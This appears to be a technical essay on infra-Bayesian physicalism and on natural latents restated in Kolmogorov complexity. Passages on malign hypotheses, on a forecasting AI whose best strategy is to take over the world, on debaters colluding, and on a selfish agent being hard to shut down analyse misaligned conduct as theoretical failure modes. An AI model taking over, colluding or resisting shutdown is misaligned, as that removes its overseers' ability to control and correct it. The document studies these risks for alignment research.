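A prior that penalizes long bridge rules only slightly still needs bridge rules. In 2021, Kosoy and Appel published infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory that does not need them. Its hypotheses describe the universe from no particular viewpoint. The agent determines what it should expect to see by checking where in that universe its own source code is running.

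The theory addresses what the Machine Intelligence Research Institute named naturalized induction, the problem of how an agent can learn about a world that contains it, with no fixed boundary between the two. An earlier attempt, *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012), defined a measure of intelligence for agents that are computed by their environment, can be modified by it, and are limited by it in time and space. Kosoy told Filan that this solution had problems and did not catch on.

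### Occam's razor from one viewpoint

Kosoy and Appel argue that bridge rules undermine the reason for preferring short programs. A simplicity prior is supposed to favor the true theory because that theory is simple. This reasoning fails if the prior counts the true theory as complicated because of its bridge rule.

A defender of AIXI can answer that the bridge rule adds only a bounded amount to M's total prediction loss. If the rule takes 1,000 bits, it adds at most about 1,000 bits of loss, which is very little for an agent that receives data from a camera. Kosoy and Appel reply that practical algorithms can learn far more slowly than M, and that a malign hypothesis can cause harm within those 1,000 bits. Neither reply shows that M predicts badly overall.

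In their main example, someone covers a robot's camera with a towel, turning every pixel black. One hypothesis is that physics is normal until all the pixels go black, after which the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, doubles. A physicist would dismiss this because the laws of nature would have to include a special case for one particular camera, and describing a camera in terms of particles takes many bits. But AIXI's program already contains a bridge rule that outputs the pixels, so the exception needs only a test for a black image and an instruction to change one number. Suppose this takes 30 bits, while describing the camera in physical terms takes 1,000. AIXI then gives the exception about a billionth of the weight of ordinary physics, while the physicist gives it $2^{-1000}$.

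A probability of a billionth is harmless for a predictor, since the first towel refutes the hypothesis. Until then, the exception fits every observation as well as ordinary physics does, so no evidence lowers its relative weight. An agent that maximizes expected reward may also act on a tiny probability if the stakes are high enough. Kosoy and Appel conclude that agents like AIXI would have high uncertainty about what follows any event that is simple in terms of their observations. "High" is an exaggeration with these figures, but the agent's estimate does differ from the physicist's.

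They also object that AIXI cannot reason properly about its own origins. The theory of evolution explains why people exist, which counts in its favor, and people use it to predict that heavy use of antibiotics will produce resistant bacteria. A Cartesian agent, whose theory places it outside the world, takes its own existence as given. Kosoy told Filan that such agents cannot reason about what led to their existence. This seems too strong, because a program in M can simulate evolution along with the rest of physics, and it needs fewer bits to pick out an observer in a universe where observers are easy to find. But this benefit is indirect, since it comes only through the length of the bridge rule.

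### Possible results of every program

The replacement begins with mathematics instead of observations. Take a finite set of programs that each output one bit. A computational universe is an assignment of an output to every program, and Γ is the set of all such assignments, so 100 programs give $2^{100}$ computational universes. Only one assignment is correct, but an agent with limited computing power doesn't know which. The programs might calculate whether a large number is prime, or what the agent's own code would do after seeing a red room. Some programs never finish. The theory assigns them an output anyway, which is harmless because there can never be evidence about that output.

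Each hypothesis also has a set Φ of possible histories of the physical universe, and can describe them in any terms, such as particles, quantum fields or the cells of the Game of Life.

A physicalist hypothesis Θ is a joint belief about Γ and Φ. It is an infra-Bayesian convex belief set, except that the probabilities in a member may sum to less than one, and lowering any of them gives another member. Suppose someone runs a program and its result appears on a screen. A good hypothesis can leave the result completely open while requiring the screen to match the program's output. Kosoy calls such a link between computations and physics entanglement. The agent doesn't need to know the links in advance, because its prior contains hypotheses with many different links and it can learn from experience which are right.

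### The bridge transform

In infra-Bayesian physicalism, a universe runs a program if the physical world would look different had the program's output been different. The bridge transform formalizes this idea by adding to each hypothesis a set α of the computational universes that the physical history leaves possible. If every member of α gives 63 as the answer to 7 × 9, the universe has run that calculation. If some members give 16 and others 42, nothing physical depends on the answer. As *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Ogren, 2025) explains, this would mean that nobody had ever worked out 7 × 9 in their head, entered it into a working calculator or arranged 63 objects in a 7-by-9 grid.

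The transform of Θ, written Br(Θ), is a set of assignments of weights to triples (y, α, x), where y is a computational universe and x is a physical history. An assignment belongs to Br(Θ) if it meets two conditions.

1. Every triple with positive weight has y in α, so the correct computational universe is always among those that physics leaves possible.
2. Take any function s from Γ to Γ and replace each y with s(y). Delete the triples in which s(y) is not in α, and then ignore α. The remaining weights on computational universes and physical histories must belong to Θ.

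The second condition checks that physics carries no information about what α leaves open. If it carries none, changing a program's output without changing the physical history should give a combination that Θ allows.

For example, suppose there is one program, whose output is 0 or 1, and one lamp, which turns red or green. The hypothesis leaves the output open but gives these probabilities for the lamp.

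| Program's output | Red | Green |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The total variation distance between the rows is half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$d_{TV} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|0.9 - 0.2| + |0.1 - 0.8|\right) = 0.7$$

Suppose the output is 0. Let $u_R$ be the probability that the universe does not run the program and the lamp is red, and let $u_G$ be the probability that the universe does not run the program and the lamp is green.

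1. The first row of the table limits $u_R$ to 0.9 and $u_G$ to 0.1.
2. Now let s change every output to 1. Where the universe runs the program, α contains only the output 0, so the second condition deletes those cases. Where it does not, α contains both outputs and the cases survive.
3. The surviving cases have an output of 1, so they must fit the second row. This limits $u_R$ to 0.2 and $u_G$ to 0.8.
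4. Together, the limits are 0.2 for red and 0.1 for green. The probability that the universe does not run the program is therefore at most 0.3, which is 1 − 0.7.

We can model the lamp's color as a mixture of two cases. With probability 0.3, the color doesn't depend on the program's output, and the lamp turns red two times out of three. With probability 0.7, the lamp turns red if the output is 0 and green if it is 1. This mixture reproduces both rows of the table. Kosoy and Appel prove that the highest possible probability of not running the program is always one minus the total variation distance between the rows. This maximum is 1 when the rows are identical and falls to 0 when they don't overlap, which means the universe certainly runs the program.

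The 0.3 is only an upper limit. Br(Θ) also allows the program to be running with certainty, because a closer look at the lamp might reveal a hum whose pitch depends on the program's output. Kosoy and Appel want a more detailed description of the world to narrow the agent's beliefs without contradicting them, and they prove that the bridge transform has this property.

The construction needs belief sets that leave the outputs of computations open. If a hypothesis were certain that a program's output was 0, changing the output to 1 would always give a forbidden combination. The second condition would then give no weight to cases where the program does not run, so the universe would count as running every program whose output the agent already knew. Kosoy says the transform degenerates in roughly this way for ordinary Bayesian hypotheses.

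### How the agent finds itself

The agent's source code, G, takes a history of actions and observations as input and outputs the next action. A program can obtain its own source code through a standard method called quining. The agent checks whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room by comparing two cases, one in which G outputs "raise the left hand" when given a red room as input and one in which it outputs "raise the right hand". If the physical world differs between the two cases, the universe runs G on that input, and the hypothesis predicts the experience. The hypothesis doesn't have to specify where the camera is.

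The number of copies makes no difference, and Kosoy argues in the interview with Filan that there is no clear way to count them. Two servers in separate rooms look like two copies of an AI, but it is unclear how many copies run on one computer that calculates every byte twice to guard against errors, or on one with thicker wires. The agent also doesn't assume that it exists. If a hypothesis describes a universe that never runs G, the agent's choice changes nothing there, so it can ignore that hypothesis when deciding. Hypotheses that explain the agent's existence, such as evolution, therefore have more influence on its decisions, as Kosoy thinks they should.

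A physicalist agent's preferences concern which computations the universe runs and what they output. Kosoy and Appel express these preferences as a loss function, L(y, α), which the agent tries to keep low. Such an agent can care about a person it will never observe, if it regards that person as a computation. All physicalist agents have loss functions over the same domain, so it is clear what it means for two of them to want the same thing. However, the agent has to treat a simulation of something as equal to the thing itself, so it cannot, for example, prefer a quantum world that simulates a classical one to a classical world that simulates a quantum one.

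To evaluate a policy, the agent keeps only the possibilities in which its code follows that policy, and takes the highest expected loss among them. But someone might run the code with false memories, and an agent that held itself responsible for its actions then could never trust its memory enough to learn. Kosoy and Appel therefore make the agent responsible for its response to a history only if the universe also runs the agent's code at every earlier stage of that history.

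Infra-Bayesian physicalism provably gives the usual answers where a sharp boundary between agent and environment exists. Translating an ordinary infra-Bayesian hypothesis about such an environment into physicalist terms leaves every policy's expected loss unchanged, provided that any computer the agent uses gives correct results and is not linked to the agent's own decisions. The two theories can differ if the environment simulates the agent in situations that never occur, because a selfish physicalist agent counts the simulated experiences as its own.

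### Where program length still matters

Even without bridge rules, the agent needs a prior ζ over physicalist hypotheses, which Kosoy and Appel intend to be a simplicity prior. They did not define one, and left finding a natural counterpart of the Solomonoff prior to future work. Kosoy suggested to Filan that one could repeat Solomonoff's construction with machines that consult an oracle, whose unpredictable answers would supply the uncertainty that no probability describes.

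Program length also enters through a measure of intelligence. Let $G^*$ be the policy that the code G implements, let ξ be a probability distribution over policies, and let $L_{pol}$ be the worst-case expected loss of a policy. The physicalist intelligence of G is

$$g(G \mid \xi; \zeta, L) = -\log \Pr_{\pi \sim \xi}\left[L_{pol}(\ulcorner G \urcorner, \pi, \zeta) \le L_{pol}(\ulcorner G \urcorner, G^*, \zeta)\right]$$

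The symbol $\ulcorner G \urcorner$ is the text of the agent's code. It appears in the formula because the bridge transform has to search for it and a selfish agent's losses refer to it. The formula is based on the probability that a random policy does at least as well as the agent's own. If that probability is 1 in 1,024, the agent's intelligence is 10 bits, using logarithms to base 2. Kosoy and Appel suggest a simplicity prior for ξ as well as for ζ.

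The measure depends on the universal machine through both ξ and ζ, but the dependence through ξ is much less serious. If a new machine changes no weight in ξ by more than a factor of $2^{100}$, those changes shift the score by at most 100 bits, a guarantee the Legg-Hutter measure lacks. But a new machine also changes ζ, which can alter which policies have low expected loss, so Leike and Hutter's objection to biased machines still seems to apply to ζ.

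A policy's Kolmogorov complexity puts an upper limit on its intelligence score. The policies that do at least as well as $G^*$ include $G^*$ itself, so the probability in the formula is at least the weight of $G^*$ in ξ. If a 1,000-bit program computes the policy, a simplicity prior gives the policy a weight of about $2^{-1000}$ or more, so its intelligence cannot be much above 1,000 bits.

This limit affects whether results about M are useful to a physicalist. A selfish physicalist agent behaves like a Cartesian agent with an unusual prior, which has to contain the agent's source code. AIXI has no finite source code, so M's dominance over every computable prior does not make AIXI roughly as good as the physicalist agent. A computable Cartesian agent has finite source code, but the code must be at least about as long as the agent's intelligence score. An agent with a score of a million bits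 gives physicalism a prior weight of about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$ and may need a great deal of data to learn it. Dominance over the physicalist prior then holds only with a constant too small to be of much use to an intelligent agent. Translating a Cartesian hypothesis into physicalist terms also requires the source code, so an intelligent physicalist agent finds it very unlikely that it stands outside the world.

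Kosoy told Filan about a possible exception. If AIXI had access to a computer with a halting oracle, a short program on that computer could implement AIXI, and the agent could use this program to state a physicalist hypothesis. Some Cartesian agents might therefore discover physicalism.

### The obstacle to a physicalist AIXI

AIXI has the highest possible Legg-Hutter score on its own machine, but a physicalist AIXI cannot be defined analogously as the agent with the highest physicalist intelligence, because g applies only to agents with source code. Any such agent has a computable policy, to which a simplicity prior gives positive weight, so its score is finite.

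Kosoy and Appel consider agents that have a separate program for each length of input, which in principle need not be computable. For these, they would need a G that satisfies

$$L_{pol}(\ulcorner G \urcorner, G^*, \zeta) = \min_\pi L_{pol}(\ulcorner G \urcorner, \pi, \zeta)$$

G appears on both sides of the equation, so it is not obvious that a solution exists. The best policy depends on where the universe runs G, but G has to be the code that implements the best policy. If we change the code to implement a better policy, the bridge transform searches for the new code instead, and a different policy may become best. Ordinary AIXI avoids this circularity because its hypotheses don't refer to its code.

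Arbitrarily intelligent agents may still exist. A program can obtain its own code by quining and then search through policies until it finds one whose loss is within a small ε of the lowest possible. Kosoy and Appel have proved their results only for finite sets and a fixed time horizon, but they expect to be able to prove that scores have no upper limit once the theory covers infinitely many time steps. Physicalism would then allow increasingly intelligent agents but no ideal agent.

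### Malign hypotheses and the agreement conjecture

In the earlier invented example, the simulators' 100-bit advantage came entirely from a shorter rule for reading data. Physicalist hypotheses have no such rule, so with equally simple laws of physics, the honest hypothesis and the simulators' would start with the same weight. Kosoy and Appel claim that malign hypotheses would then no longer be overwhelmingly likely, though not that manipulation would be impossible. They say an AI could therefore protect itself by acting only where all its serious hypotheses agree.

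That is plausible but not proved. The agent's simplicity prior has no agreed definition, so nobody can yet calculate the weights of the two hypotheses. The simulators' universe might also have simpler laws than ours. If its laws took 300 bits and ours took 400, the simulators would regain their advantage of $2^{100}$.

In response to this kind of case, Kosoy conjectures that a version of Robert Aumann's agreement theorem holds for physicalist agents in the same universe, since none of them gives its own viewpoint a special status. Aumann proved that if two people have the same prior, and their probabilities for an event are common knowledge between them, those probabilities must be equal. Cartesian agents don't meet the first condition, because each has a prior about its own observations, so an AI and its user could look at the same evidence and disagree about whether they live in a simulation.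 If the conjecture is true, simulators could deceive a physicalist AI only if a rational user would believe in them too.

Such a theorem would have to deal with a problem in the bridge transform. If a hypothesis includes some mathematical fact, the transform always treats that fact as physically recorded. Two agents who know different theorems might then disagree about which computations the universe runs. Kosoy and Appel point out that an agent is part of the universe, so when it learns a fact, the universe then contains a record of it. They suggest there may still be an objective answer, but do not work this out formally.

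The theorem would also have to apply to people, who may not reason as physicalists. Kosoy has proposed a variant in which the AI gives itself no special place in the universe but treats its user as having one. The AI could then believe in a simulation for bad reasons, but the user would find the same reasons convincing, so the two would still agree.

The proved results show that the bridge transform exists for every hypothesis on finite sets, handles finer descriptions consistently and agrees with the older theory in the cases described above. None of them bounds how much a physicalist agent loses while it learns. Kosoy told Filan that simple bounds should be attainable if the agent can identify its universe by an experiment that causes it almost no loss. In later work Kosoy concentrates on learning about computations, because an agent cannot in general learn about the physical universe safely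 when some mistakes are irreversible.

Physicalism can also make an AI more dangerous. People might train an AI only to make accurate forecasts, hoping this gives it no reason to do anything else. A physicalist version scores well if the universe runs its code on inputs that show its forecasts coming true. Kosoy observes that its best strategy is to take over the world and then run the code on such inputs. Kosoy therefore considers physicalism a counterproductive defense against simulators for most alignment methods that do not learn human values. Physicalist Superimitation, the protocol in Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, is meant to avoid this problem by learning the user's values and acting on them.

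### The monotonicity principle

The strongest known objection to the original theory is that its agents can never gain by preventing a computation. They plan for the worst case, and the bridge transform always allows for the possibility that a program runs. Suppose the program in the lamp example simulates a person in agony, and the loss is 1 if the universe runs it and 0 if not. The probability that it runs can be anything from 0.7 to 1, so the worst-case expected loss is 1. Disconnecting the lamp from the program completely would not lower this loss, because something too small to see might still depend on the program.

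Now suppose the program simulates a happy person, and the loss is 1 if the universe does not run it. The worst-case loss is 0.3 with the lamp connected and 1 with it disconnected. The agent therefore has a reason to run programs that simulate happy people, but no reason to avoid running terrible ones.

Under what Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle, running more computations can never increase the agent's loss. They prove that an agent given a loss function that violates the principle behaves as though it had a monotone one. For example, an agent that cares only about seeing a red room and seeing a green room must rank seeing both at least as high as seeing either one, and seeing either one at least as high as seeing neither. For a selfish agent, death is always the worst outcome, which makes such an agent hard to shut down. For an agent with wider concerns, the worst outcome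 is the destruction of everything it values, and creating another world can never increase its loss, however miserable that world's inhabitants are.

The principle also rules out debate, a proposed safety method in which two AIs argue opposite sides, one with loss L and the other with loss −L. If both losses satisfy the principle, L cannot depend on which computations run. Two physicalist debaters would do better to take over the world together and run each debater's code on an input indicating that it has won.

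Most people think that some lives and some worlds are worse than nothing, which conflicts with the monotonicity principle. Kosoy and Appel discuss several responses. Humans may not be perfect physicalists, or the formalism may contain a mistake. Someone who seems to prefer death to a terrible life may be hoping for an afterlife, since nobody has experienced being dead. People could also accept the principle and its odd consequences. Kosoy and Appel add that a monotone AI might do little harm in practice, because it would go wrong mainly when choosing between total destruction and something even worse, or when creating separate worlds of which some were bad. They admit they may have overlooked other ways for it to fail.

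*Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* argues that the problem does not come from physicalism alone. Suppose an agent can get a child an ice cream by creating a person and torturing them for a hundred years. If the agent knows nothing about the inside of quarks, its worst case is that they already contain vast numbers of identical people suffering the same torture. If each additional copy adds less badness than the one before, one more adds almost nothing. The worst case contains no hidden ice creams, so the child's ice cream keeps its full value and the agent chooses the torture. A reply in the comments correctly points out that this follows only if the agent's beliefs allow anything to be happening in places it cannot see. An infra-Bayesian agent whose hypotheses restrict what happens there would not reason this way, but the original bridge transform assumes this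 unlimited uncertainty.

### A revision without monotonicity

Kosoy later found a way to remove the principle, and Ogren explains this approach and develops it with proofs. In the revised theory, a hypothesis is directly a belief about pairs (y, α) and must meet two conditions. The correct computational universe y must be in α, as before. If the hypothesis treats a computational universe as consistent with physics, it must also allow that universe to be the correct one. For example, a hypothesis that allows universe 1 to be correct while physics leaves universes 1, 2 and 3 open must also allow each of the other two to be correct with the same α. The agent therefore cannot be sure that 7 × 9 is 63 unless the universe has run the calculation. These conditions do not require a hypothesis to allow for every program running.

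A new "conservative" bridge transform produces hypotheses of this kind from joint beliefs about computations and physics. It starts with the output of the original transform and keeps only the members in which physics leaves as much open as possible. It then adds the members needed to satisfy the second condition and to make the result a valid belief set. Roughly, it assumes that the universe does not run a program unless the hypothesis gives a reason it must.

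In the lamp example, the conservative transform puts the worst-case probability that the program runs at 0.7 instead of 1. Disconnecting the lamp from the program lowers that probability to 0, so an agent that wants to prevent the agony now has a reason to do it.

Ogren proves that the conservative transform always gives a valid hypothesis. If a belief is already a valid hypothesis, the transform leaves it unchanged, so the transform can produce every valid hypothesis, including those that violate monotonicity.

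Kosoy and Appel had originally considered keeping only these extreme members, as the revision does, but rejected the idea because a finer description of the world could then contradict a coarser one. Suppose the agent discovers that the lamp's hum always reveals the program's output. Under the original transform, the probability range of 0.7 to 1 narrows to exactly 1. Under the conservative transform, the agent had put the probability at no more than 0.7, but the correct figure is 1. Kosoy and Appel expected this kind of inconsistency to interfere with learning in some way.

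Kosoy now regards the revised version as more natural, but thinks the old principle still reflects a real limit on learning. An agent can learn that the universe is running a program, but can never confidently learn that it isn't running it. So the revised agent can want to prevent suffering, but it cannot confirm by experiment that it has succeeded.

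## Natural latents restated in Kolmogorov complexity

Physicalist agents all have preferences about the computations that the universe runs. But someone who wants an AI to look after dogs still has to find the part of the AI's world model that represents dogs, and there may not be one.

Research on natural latents starts from the natural abstraction hypothesis. According to Topos Institute's *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, most human concepts summarize the information in one chunk of the world that is relevant far away, and a wide range of minds converge on approximately the same concepts. For example, the molecules in one corner of a container of gas carry almost no information about those in the opposite corner except the gas's temperature. Any mind that predicts one corner from the other therefore needs something equivalent to temperature.

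Language gives some evidence for the hypothesis. There are $2^{8{,}000{,}000}$ possible one-megabyte images, and someone learning an arbitrary rule for sorting them into dogs and non-dogs would need roughly that many labeled examples. Children need only a handful, so they must have picked out dogs as a likely category before hearing the word. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, add that different neural networks largely converge on common internal representations, many of which people can interpret. But this evidence doesn't guarantee that two models share any particular concept, because they can make identical predictions with very different internal structures.

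### Mediation and redundancy

The probabilistic theory concerns two Bayesian agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to some observable quantities $X_1, \ldots, X_n$. Their models also contain latent variables, which help to explain the observations but are not among them, such as the unknown bias of a coin. A latent variable Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: the observables are independent of one another given Λ, so Λ holds all the information they share.
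- Redundancy: each observable on its own determines Λ, so Λ holds only information present in every one.

In practice both conditions hold only approximately. For redundancy, this means that the entropy $H(\Lambda|X_i)$ is at most some small ε. This entropy is the average number of bits needed to specify Λ to someone who knows $X_i$. Temperature approximately meets both conditions if the observables are well-separated chunks of gas. For the general properties of dogs, the observables have to be large random groups of dogs, because a single dog might have three legs.

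The central theorem states that if Λ meets the mediation condition and Λ′ meets the redundancy condition, then Λ determines Λ′. The simplest case has two observables, where $X_1$ determines Λ′ exactly and $X_2$ determines it to within ε. Given Λ, $X_2$ carries no further information about $X_1$, and so none about Λ′. Hence

$$H(\Lambda'|\Lambda) = H(\Lambda'|\Lambda, X_2) \le H(\Lambda'|X_2) \le \varepsilon$$

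For example, suppose all biases of a coin are equally likely, and someone flips it in two batches of 1,000. The bias mediates between the two batches. Let Λ′ be the side that came up more often in the first batch, which is usually also the more frequent side in the second. Wentworth and Lorell calculate that someone who sees only the second batch has an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about Λ′. By the inequality above, someone who knows the exact bias is on average no more uncertain than that.

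A natural latent meets both conditions, so any two natural latents over the same observables determine each other. Wentworth and Lorell also prove a converse. If Alice wants a latent that Bob can compute from his own, whichever mediator he uses, she must choose a natural latent. Bob might use $X_1$ or $X_2$ itself as his mediator, so each must determine Alice's latent, which is the redundancy condition.

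### The two conditions for strings

In *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar*, Wentworth and Lorell replace random variables with particular strings, and entropy with Kolmogorov complexity. They divide a near-shortest description into a common part Λ and a detail string $\varphi_i$ for each data string $x_i$. The universal machine must print $x_i$ when given Λ and $\varphi_i$. Most work on Kolmogorov complexity uses only the length of the shortest program, not its internal structure.

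- Mediation: the total length of Λ and all the detail strings is within ε bits of the shortest possible for printing every $x_i$ in this way.
- Redundancy: for each $x_i$ separately, the length of Λ and one detail string is within ε bits of the shortest possible for printing that $x_i$.

The detail strings may differ between the two conditions. Either condition is easy to meet alone. Mediation holds if Λ contains the shortest description of the whole data set and each $\varphi_i$ is the number i. Redundancy holds if Λ is empty and each $\varphi_i$ is the shortest program for $x_i$.

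Suppose three strings begin with the same 1,000 random bits, r, and each ends with 100 random bits of its own, $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$. Each string has a complexity of about 1,100 bits, and all three together have a complexity of about 1,300 bits, since r needs to appear only once. The table leaves out the few dozen bits of instructions for joining the pieces.

| Contents of Λ | Bits to describe all three strings (shortest: 1,300) | Most bits to describe one string (shortest: 1,100) |
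|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3,300 | 1,100 |
| The first 600 bits of r | 2,100 | 1,100 |
| r | 1,300 | 1,100 |
| r and $a_1$ | 1,300 | 1,200 |
| r, $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ | 1,300 | 1,300 |

Only r meets both conditions. If Λ leaves out part of r, the three detail strings have to repeat it. If Λ includes $a_1$, the description of $x_2$ contains 100 bits unrelated to $x_2$.

Other strings carrying the same information are also natural, such as r with every bit flipped.

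### The isomorphism theorem

Suppose Λ meets the mediation condition to within ε bits, and Λ′ meets the redundancy condition to within ε′ bits, for the same strings and the same machine. Wentworth and Lorell prove that

$$K(\Lambda'|\Lambda) \le O(\varepsilon + \varepsilon' + \log K(x_1, \ldots, x_n))$$

A short program can therefore compute Λ′ from Λ. If both strings meet both conditions, a short program can also compute Λ from Λ′, and Wentworth and Lorell call the two strings approximately isomorphic.

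Their proof adapts Bayesian networks, diagrams in which arrows show which variables depend on which. The nodes here are strings. The error of a diagram is the number of bits lost by describing each string using only its parents, the strings with arrows leading to it, instead of describing everything together:

$$\sum_i K(s_i\,|\,\text{parents of } s_i) - K(s_1, \ldots, s_m)$$

1. The mediation condition implies that the diagram $x_1 \leftarrow \Lambda \rightarrow x_2$ has a small error. In other words, $x_1$ and $x_2$ have almost nothing in common beyond Λ.
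2. The redundancy condition makes Λ′ part of a near-shortest program for $x_1$. A string has few near-shortest programs, so a short search program can compute Λ′ from $x_1$. The same is true of $x_2$.
3. Attach one copy of Λ′ to $x_1$ and another to $x_2$. The longer chain $\Lambda' \leftarrow x_1 \leftarrow \Lambda \rightarrow x_2 \rightarrow \Lambda'$ also has a small error.
4. Remove $x_1$ and $x_2$ from the chain, which adds at most a logarithmic error and leaves $\Lambda' \leftarrow \Lambda \rightarrow \Lambda'$. The error of this diagram is approximately $K(\Lambda'|\Lambda)$, which must therefore be small.

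Wentworth and Lorell compare Λ to a pipe between the two strings. Information found at both ends must have gone through the pipe.

The logarithmic term covers the bits needed to state how long the programs' inputs are. The O-notation also omits constants that depend on the machine. One reader asked exactly what else they depend on. This matters for short strings like those in the table, because with a constant of several hundred bits the theorem would put almost no constraint on them. If the two agents use different machines, the length of an interpreter between the machines is added to ε and ε′.

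### Strings without a natural latent

Now let $x_1$ and $x_2$ also share 50 random bits, b, that $x_3$ lacks. The shortest descriptions are 1,150 bits each for $x_1$ and $x_2$, 1,100 for $x_3$, and 1,350 for all three together.

If Λ is r, the details of both $x_1$ and $x_2$ must include b, and the joint description takes 1,400 bits, which is 50 too many. If Λ contains r and b, the joint description is as short as possible, but the description of $x_3$ grows to 1,150 bits, also 50 too many. Putting half of b into Λ makes both descriptions 25 bits too long.

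No other choice of Λ eliminates the error. Suppose the description of $x_3$ is e bits too long. Λ can then hold at most about e bits of information that $x_3$ lacks, so it leaves at least about 50 − e bits of b unspecified. The details of $x_1$ and $x_2$ must each include those bits, which makes the joint description at least about 50 − e bits too long. The two errors therefore add up to at least about 50 bits. In strings this short, the hidden terms could be larger than the mismatch. If every length were a million times greater, the mismatch would be 50 million bits, while the logarithm of the total length would rise only from about 10 to about 30.

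Wentworth and Lorell remark that a latent natural over many strings is also natural over any two of them. A reader doubted this because two strings may share more than the whole group does, but in that case the whole group has no natural latent. This happens in the example, where the natural latent is r together with b for $x_1$ and $x_2$, but r alone for $x_1$ and $x_3$.

Many everyday categories probably have this structure. Fir trees share more with one another than with acacias, so a collection of individual trees has no natural latent. Another reader suggested a hierarchy, with one latent for firs, one for acacias, and "tree" as a latent over those two.

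Two strings can share information that no single string captures. *Kolmogorov complexity as a language* (Shen, 2011) contrasts two cases. In the first, two overlapping pieces of a random string share their overlap, which anyone can copy out, as with r above. In the second, a random line and a random point on it share information that can't be extracted this way. If the plane's coordinates come from a finite field with $2^{1000}$ elements, the point and the line each take 2,000 bits to describe. Together they take only 3,000, because someone who knows the line needs just 1,000 more bits to locate the point, so they share 1,000 bits of information.

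Yet no 1,000-bit string holds this information in a form that a short program could compute from the point alone and also from the line alone. Shen reports that for any string z, a typical point a and a line b through it satisfy

$$K(z) \le 2K(z|a) + 2K(z|b)$$

up to a logarithmic term. If Λ meets the redundancy condition to within e bits, it can hold only about 4e bits of information. It then leaves at least 1,000 − 4e shared bits that the joint description has to repeat. The errors in mediation and redundancy cannot both be below about 200 bits.

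Peter Gács and János Körner discovered this phenomenon for random variables in 1973. *Common information revisited* (Razenshteyn, 2011) measures it by looking for one shared message and two private ones that together reconstruct a pair of strings, the same division as Λ, $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$. According to *An operational characterization of mutual information in algorithmic information theory* (2017), two pairs can have all the same complexities even if a single string captures the shared information in only one of them, so complexities alone do not determine whether a pair can be divided this way.

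### Two inductors order drinks

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the theorem with a customer and a bartender who both reason by Solomonoff induction. The customer points to an unfamiliar drink and asks for one of those. The bartender checks by pointing to a picture, the customer agrees, and the drink that arrives is what the customer expected. If the customer had sorted drinks by color and the bartender by alcohol content, the customer might have wanted a blue drink and received a pink one of the same strength.

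In the simplest case, the bar serves only shots of vodka. Both inductors have observed the same shots, $x_1$ to $x_n$, and each has found a natural latent over them. By the theorem, the two latents are approximately isomorphic. The bartender makes a new shot by combining one latent with fresh random detail. The customer can compress the new shot about as well with the other latent, so the shot does not surprise the customer.

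With several kinds of drink, the inductors also have to agree on the categories. Suppose that, among eight drinks, one string is natural over drinks 1, 2, 5 and 7, another over 3 and 4, and a third over 6 and 8, and that the three groups share no information. Only one division of the drinks has this structure, because two drinks must be in the same group exactly when they share information. Both inductors therefore find the same groups, and the theorem applies within each group.

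This explains how the two can agree on a category after pointing at a single example, but only under strong assumptions. Both must use the same machine, or machines with short interpreters between them. They must also have observed the same drinks and already divide the world into individual drinks. Wentworth and Lorell call this last assumption their most egregious simplification.

The two inductors also need the same background knowledge. Every drink in a real bar is a liquid in a container, so without background knowledge all drinks share information and belong to one group. That group would have no natural latent, because two gins share more information with each other than with a beer. Wentworth and Lorell therefore let the machine consult everything that both inductors already know, so that only the differences between kinds of drink remain to be described. They guess that natural latents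 also organize most of this background knowledge, in which case the inductors could agree on what to include. This guess may be right, but the approach shifts much of the problem of agreement to the background knowledge, which the theorem does not cover.

The division into objects causes trouble in other cases too. Nobody can recognize a dog from one atom, so "dog" fails the redundancy condition if the strings describe single atoms. Wentworth accepts that full redundancy is the wrong condition for most everyday concepts. A weaker version, in which dropping any one part loses nothing, is too weak, because people can recognize a dog with far more than one atom missing. Wentworth would like a condition based on recognizing the dog from most random samples of, say, 2 percent of its atoms. The obvious version fails because someone can encode information so that any 2 percent of the parts reveal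 it and any smaller share reveals nothing.

### Kosoy's review

Kosoy reviewed *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* favorably. The theorem made Kosoy more confident that natural latents are useful for the foundations of agency and are not just a by-product of relying too heavily on Bayesian networks. Kosoy also had not seen a version of Bayesian networks for Kolmogorov complexity.

Kosoy thought the most important omission was a rigorous example or proof that natural latents exist for strings. Kosoy guessed that if a complex program Λ halts on every input and is run on long random inputs $\varphi_i$, then with high probability Λ is a natural latent for the outputs.

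The strings that share r have this form, with Λ as the program "print r, then the input". But the guess is too general. For example, Λ could contain a random table of 1,024 bits and print its input followed by one bit of the table, at the position given by the input's first ten bits. Each output reveals only one bit of the table, so Λ is far from meeting the redundancy condition. The construction must also require that nearly every output reveals nearly all of Λ.

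Kosoy also sees a similarity to sophistication, a concept from algorithmic statistics. Researchers in that field divide a single string's description into regularities and random detail, and sophistication is roughly the smallest number of bits needed for the regularities. This division resembles the one between Λ and $\varphi_i$, but the results can differ greatly. A string of 1,000 coin flips has almost no sophistication because it is all random detail, but if several strings contain the same 1,000 flips, those flips are their natural latent. Low sophistication also does not ensure that a natural latent exists. *Algorithmic statistics, prediction and machine learning* (2015) shows that the point, the line and the pair are each typical of a simple model, even though no string captures what the point and the line share.

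Kosoy's last doubt is that the string conditions leave out agents' values. Wentworth and Lorell's theory is meant to explain how reasonable agents form categories, but agents pay more attention to features that affect their decisions. Someone with a nut allergy may sort drinks by whether they contain nuts, even if that accounts for very little of the information the drinks share. The string conditions count every bit equally, so they cannot represent these differences in importance. Kosoy suggests that rate-distortion theory might help, since it studies how far one can compress data when some errors matter more than others.

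### Soares's criticism and the replies

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute shares Wentworth's hope of finding concepts that even a superintelligence would use. But after long discussions with Wentworth about an earlier version of the mathematics, Soares concluded that Wentworth was claiming more in English than the theorems supported.

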